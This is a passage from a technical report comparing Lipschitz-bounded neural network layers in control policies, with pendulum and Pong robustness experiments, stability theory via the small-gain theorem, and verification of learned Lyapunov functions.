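The policy applies up to 1 newton-metre of torque in either direction. The penalty at each step is α² + 0.1α̇² + 0.001u², where α is the pendulum's angle from upright, α̇ its angular velocity and u the torque. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, so a tiny measurement error near a switching point reverses the torque.

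Barbara and colleagues compared sandwich policies with ordinary networks that had no Lipschitz bound. Both kinds had four layers and tanh activations, with 21 neurons per sandwich layer and 32 per ordinary layer to keep the parameter counts similar. They trained ten networks of each kind and tested them on 1,024 simulated pendulums with random starting positions.

Without disturbances, a sandwich policy with γ = 4 scored −157 and the ordinary policy −153, so the bound lowered the score only slightly. The researchers then delayed the measurements by 0.1 seconds, or let an attacker shift them by up to 0.11 in Euclidean length. In both cases the sandwich policy could still hold the pendulum upright, with minor oscillations under attack, but the ordinary policy could not.

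Robustness rose steadily as the bound fell, up to a point. At γ = 3 the policies performed worse even without disturbances, probably because no good policy for this task is that smooth. The training settings, if anything, favoured the ordinary networks, because the researchers had tuned them for those networks and reused them unchanged for the bounded ones. The experiment shows that a bound helps, but not that the sandwich layer is better than other bounded layers, because it included no others.

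### Playing Pong

The Pong experiment compares layers. The policy receives greyscale images of the game and moves a paddle against a computer opponent. The reward is the difference in goals, which ranges from −21 to 21. The researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network and four kinds of bounded network, each at five Lipschitz bounds and from four random initialisations. The table gives the average reward without disturbances. The ordinary network scored 20.1.

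| Layer | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 20 | γ = 60 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | −20.2 | −19.4 | −18.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| AOL | −18.9 | −16.9 | −9.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 13.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 17.5 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 |

Spectrally normalized and AOL policies lost at every Lipschitz bound γ up to 20. Sandwich policies nearly matched the ordinary network at γ = 10 and were the best of the four policy types at γ = 5.

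Smooth policies can win, although the spectrally normalized ones failed. The sandwich policies with γ = 10 won by more than 19 goals and were about as smooth as the spectrally normalized policies with γ = 20, which lost by almost 19. The steepest slopes the researchers could find were 6.90 in the sandwich policies and 6.05 in the spectrally normalized ones. The cap of 1 on each weight matrix cannot fully explain the failure, because orthogonal layers have the same cap and played well. Spectral normalization also allows smaller singular values, which probably let much of the signal fade.

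Slow learning also contributed. Spectrally normalized and AOL policies with large bounds learned to win, but much more slowly than the ordinary network. All the networks used default settings chosen for ordinary convolutional networks, so longer training or separate tuning might have narrowed the gaps. Barbara and colleagues suspect that even the sandwich policies with γ = 5 had not finished training.

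To measure robustness, they looked for the smallest disturbance that made each policy lose, averaged over 20 games per network. They tried random noise and two kinds of attack, one limited in Euclidean length and the other in the largest change to any pixel. They did not attack policies that already lost without disturbances. Larger numbers mean greater robustness, but the three kinds of disturbance use different measures of size.

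| Policy | γ | Steepest slope found | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 60 | 24.7 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 8.99 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Orthogonal | 20 | 16.6 | 23.1 | 129 | 1.36 |
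| Orthogonal | 100 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The sandwich policy with γ = 10 withstood the largest disturbances of all three kinds, and its score was only 0.6 goals lower than the ordinary network's. Beating it took a Euclidean attack more than ten times as large as the one that beat the ordinary network, or enough noise to make the game hard for a person. The successful Euclidean attacks made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place and hid the puck's exact position.

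At looser bounds, the sandwich layer's advantage over orthogonal layers largely disappears. Orthogonal policies resisted Euclidean attacks better at γ = 20, 60 and 100, although sandwich policies were more robust to random noise at every bound. Orthogonal policies also came closer to their certified bounds, reaching 90% of the bound at γ = 10 compared with 69% for sandwich policies, but this did not make them better policies here. Barbara and colleagues attribute the sandwich layer's success at small γ to the wider range of networks it can represent.

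The spectrally normalized policy with γ = 60 was easier to beat than the ordinary network, even though its steepest slope was a thirtieth as large. It won by only 1.2 goals when undisturbed, so a slight disturbance was enough to make it lose. The test therefore measures playing strength as well as sensitivity.

Pong gives no gradient of the reward, so the attacks maximised the change in the network's output on each frame instead of directly minimising the reward. Stronger attacks may therefore exist.

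Spectral normalization is still used in robotics. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies it to the walking policy of a humanoid robot.

### What a bound on the policy establishes

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a policy's action changes when the observation changes. A policy with γ = 4 changes its action by at most 0.44 when the observation changes by 0.11. This limit holds at each step, but the effect over many steps depends on the system that the policy controls.

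A bound on a policy's Lipschitz constant does not determine whether the policy stabilizes the system. For example, suppose the state x is a single number and follows xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ, where u is the action. The policy u = 0 has Lipschitz constant 0, and the state doubles at every step. The policies u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x both have Lipschitz constant 1.5, but the first halves the state at every step and the second multiplies it by 3.5.

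A Lipschitz bound γ that is too small can make stability impossible. For this system, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at least 2 − γ per step, so no policy with γ below 1 can stabilise it.

A Lipschitz bound on the policy proves stability if the system is already stable and responds weakly enough to the actions. The small-gain theorem requires the product of the Lipschitz bounds around the loop to be less than 1. For xₜ₊₁ = ½xₜ + uₜ, a change in the actions changes the states by at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times as much, so every policy with a Lipschitz bound γ < ½ keeps the system stable. The policy u = −x also keeps it stable, since it gives xₜ₊₁ = −½xₜ, but the theorem cannot prove this because u = x has the same Lipschitz constant and makes the state grow.

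*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* measures how much this simplification loosens a robustness bound in a spacecraft docking problem. A conventional controller steers the craft, a tanh network adds a correction, and the thrusters may be off by 5%. The bound limits how strongly disturbances in thrust can affect the craft's relative position and velocity. Reducing the network to a single Lipschitz bound gives 1.79 at best. A semidefinite program that includes every layer gives 1.15, and the paper's faster method gives 1.23.

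All these calculations need a model of the system. More generally, no choice of network can guarantee that a learned policy is stable without prior knowledge of the system, as Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *React to Surprises*. They start from a controller that already stabilises the system and add an observer, which predicts each measurement from earlier measurements and actions. The learned network receives only the prediction errors. The observer accounts for the network's actions, so if the model is exact, those actions cause no prediction errors and the network cannot set off a feedback loop. Under suitable conditions, adding any stable network is then safe. The guarantee weakens for nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances, where responses to those disturbances stay bounded but may no longer be Lipschitz.

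The added network usually needs a memory, which must be stable. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) build such a network by connecting a 1-Lipschitz feedforward network in a loop with a learned linear system. They use the small-gain theorem to prove that the combined network gradually forgets its starting state. The theorem is less restrictive here because training adjusts both parts together. R2DN performed about as well as recurrent equilibrium networks, which must solve an equation at every time step, on control and other tasks, and it ran up to ten times faster. Sandwich layers can supply the 1-Lipschitz part, but so can the other layers compared in this report.

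### Learning a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing as the system moves, like the energy of a swing slowed by friction. Finding one proves that the system settles at the target. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train one network as the Lyapunov function V and another as the controller. They require V to decrease under every disturbance up to a known size, except in a small ball around the target. Meeting this requirement proves that the system ends up near the target and stays there.

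The main experiments use sandwich layers for both the Lyapunov function V and the controller. In principle, the Lipschitz bound on V is not restrictive, because dividing a Lyapunov function by a positive number gives another Lyapunov function. The controller must be strong enough to stabilise the system, so its bound is much larger. For an inverted pendulum, the bound is 1 for V and 38 for the controller.

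Training checks the conditions only at sampled states. To check them everywhere, the program divides the state space into boxes. If V has Lipschitz bound γ, its value anywhere in a box is at least

V(midpoint) − γ · (half the box's diagonal).

For example, if V is 0.5 at the midpoint, γ = 1 and half the diagonal is 0.2, then V is at least 0.3 throughout the box. If this lower bound is not positive, the program splits the box and tries again. On the pendulum, the Lipschitz bound also shows without any search that the verified region contains the exempt ball. The ball has radius 0.3, so V is at most 0.3 inside it, and the region contains all states where V is at most 1.19.

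The Lipschitz bound alone is enough only for small systems. With two-layer networks, using it to check the decrease condition took 0.17 seconds for the pendulum, which has two state variables. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four, the check was unfinished after four hours. Wei and colleagues therefore also derive bounds on the network's second and third derivatives, which give much more accurate estimates in small boxes. With these bounds, the cart-and-pole check took 13 seconds.

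The choice of layer clearly affected the pendulum results. The table gives the share of the state space from which the learned controller provably works, averaged over networks of two, three and four layers.

| Layer | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 59.52% | 5.34% |
| Orthogonal | 61.31% | 5.30% |
| Sandwich | 73.75% | 5.40% |

On the pendulum, a classical linear controller covered 23.28% and an earlier neural method 28.57%. Most of the improvement therefore occurred regardless of layer type, and sandwich layers added another 12 to 14 percentage points. On the cart and pole, the three layer types were almost equal, so something other than the layer probably limited the region. Wei and colleagues fixed Ψ = I in the sandwich layers of V. With tanh activations this excludes some functions, so a trainable Ψ might have done better.

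Sandwich layers can also take longer to verify, because larger bounds on the second derivatives require smaller boxes. With Ψ = I, the general bound is 2√2 (about 2.8) times as large as for the other two layers, because the matrices on either side of the activation can each have norm √2. The next table gives the time in seconds to check the decrease condition on the cart and pole.

| Layers in V | Spectral normalization | Orthogonal | Sandwich |
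|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.45 | 13.04 | 13.28 |
| 3 | 22.56 | 25.66 | 29.24 |
| 4 | 40.59 | 58.87 | 78.25 |

On the pendulum, sandwich networks were instead faster, taking about 0.7 seconds while the others took about 1 second. The number of state variables affects the time far more than the type of layer does. A simulated drone with six state variables took over eight minutes, and a robot arm with eight took nine and a half hours.

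The proof also depends on the model of the system, but it can allow for errors in that model. Suppose the error is zero at the target and has Lipschitz constants Kₓ with respect to the state and Kᵤ with respect to the action. If the controller has bound γ, the error at state x is at most

(Kₓ + Kᵤγ)‖x‖.

The program can treat this as one more disturbance. A smaller bound on the controller reduces the disturbance that V must tolerate, as long as the controller is still strong enough to stabilise the system.
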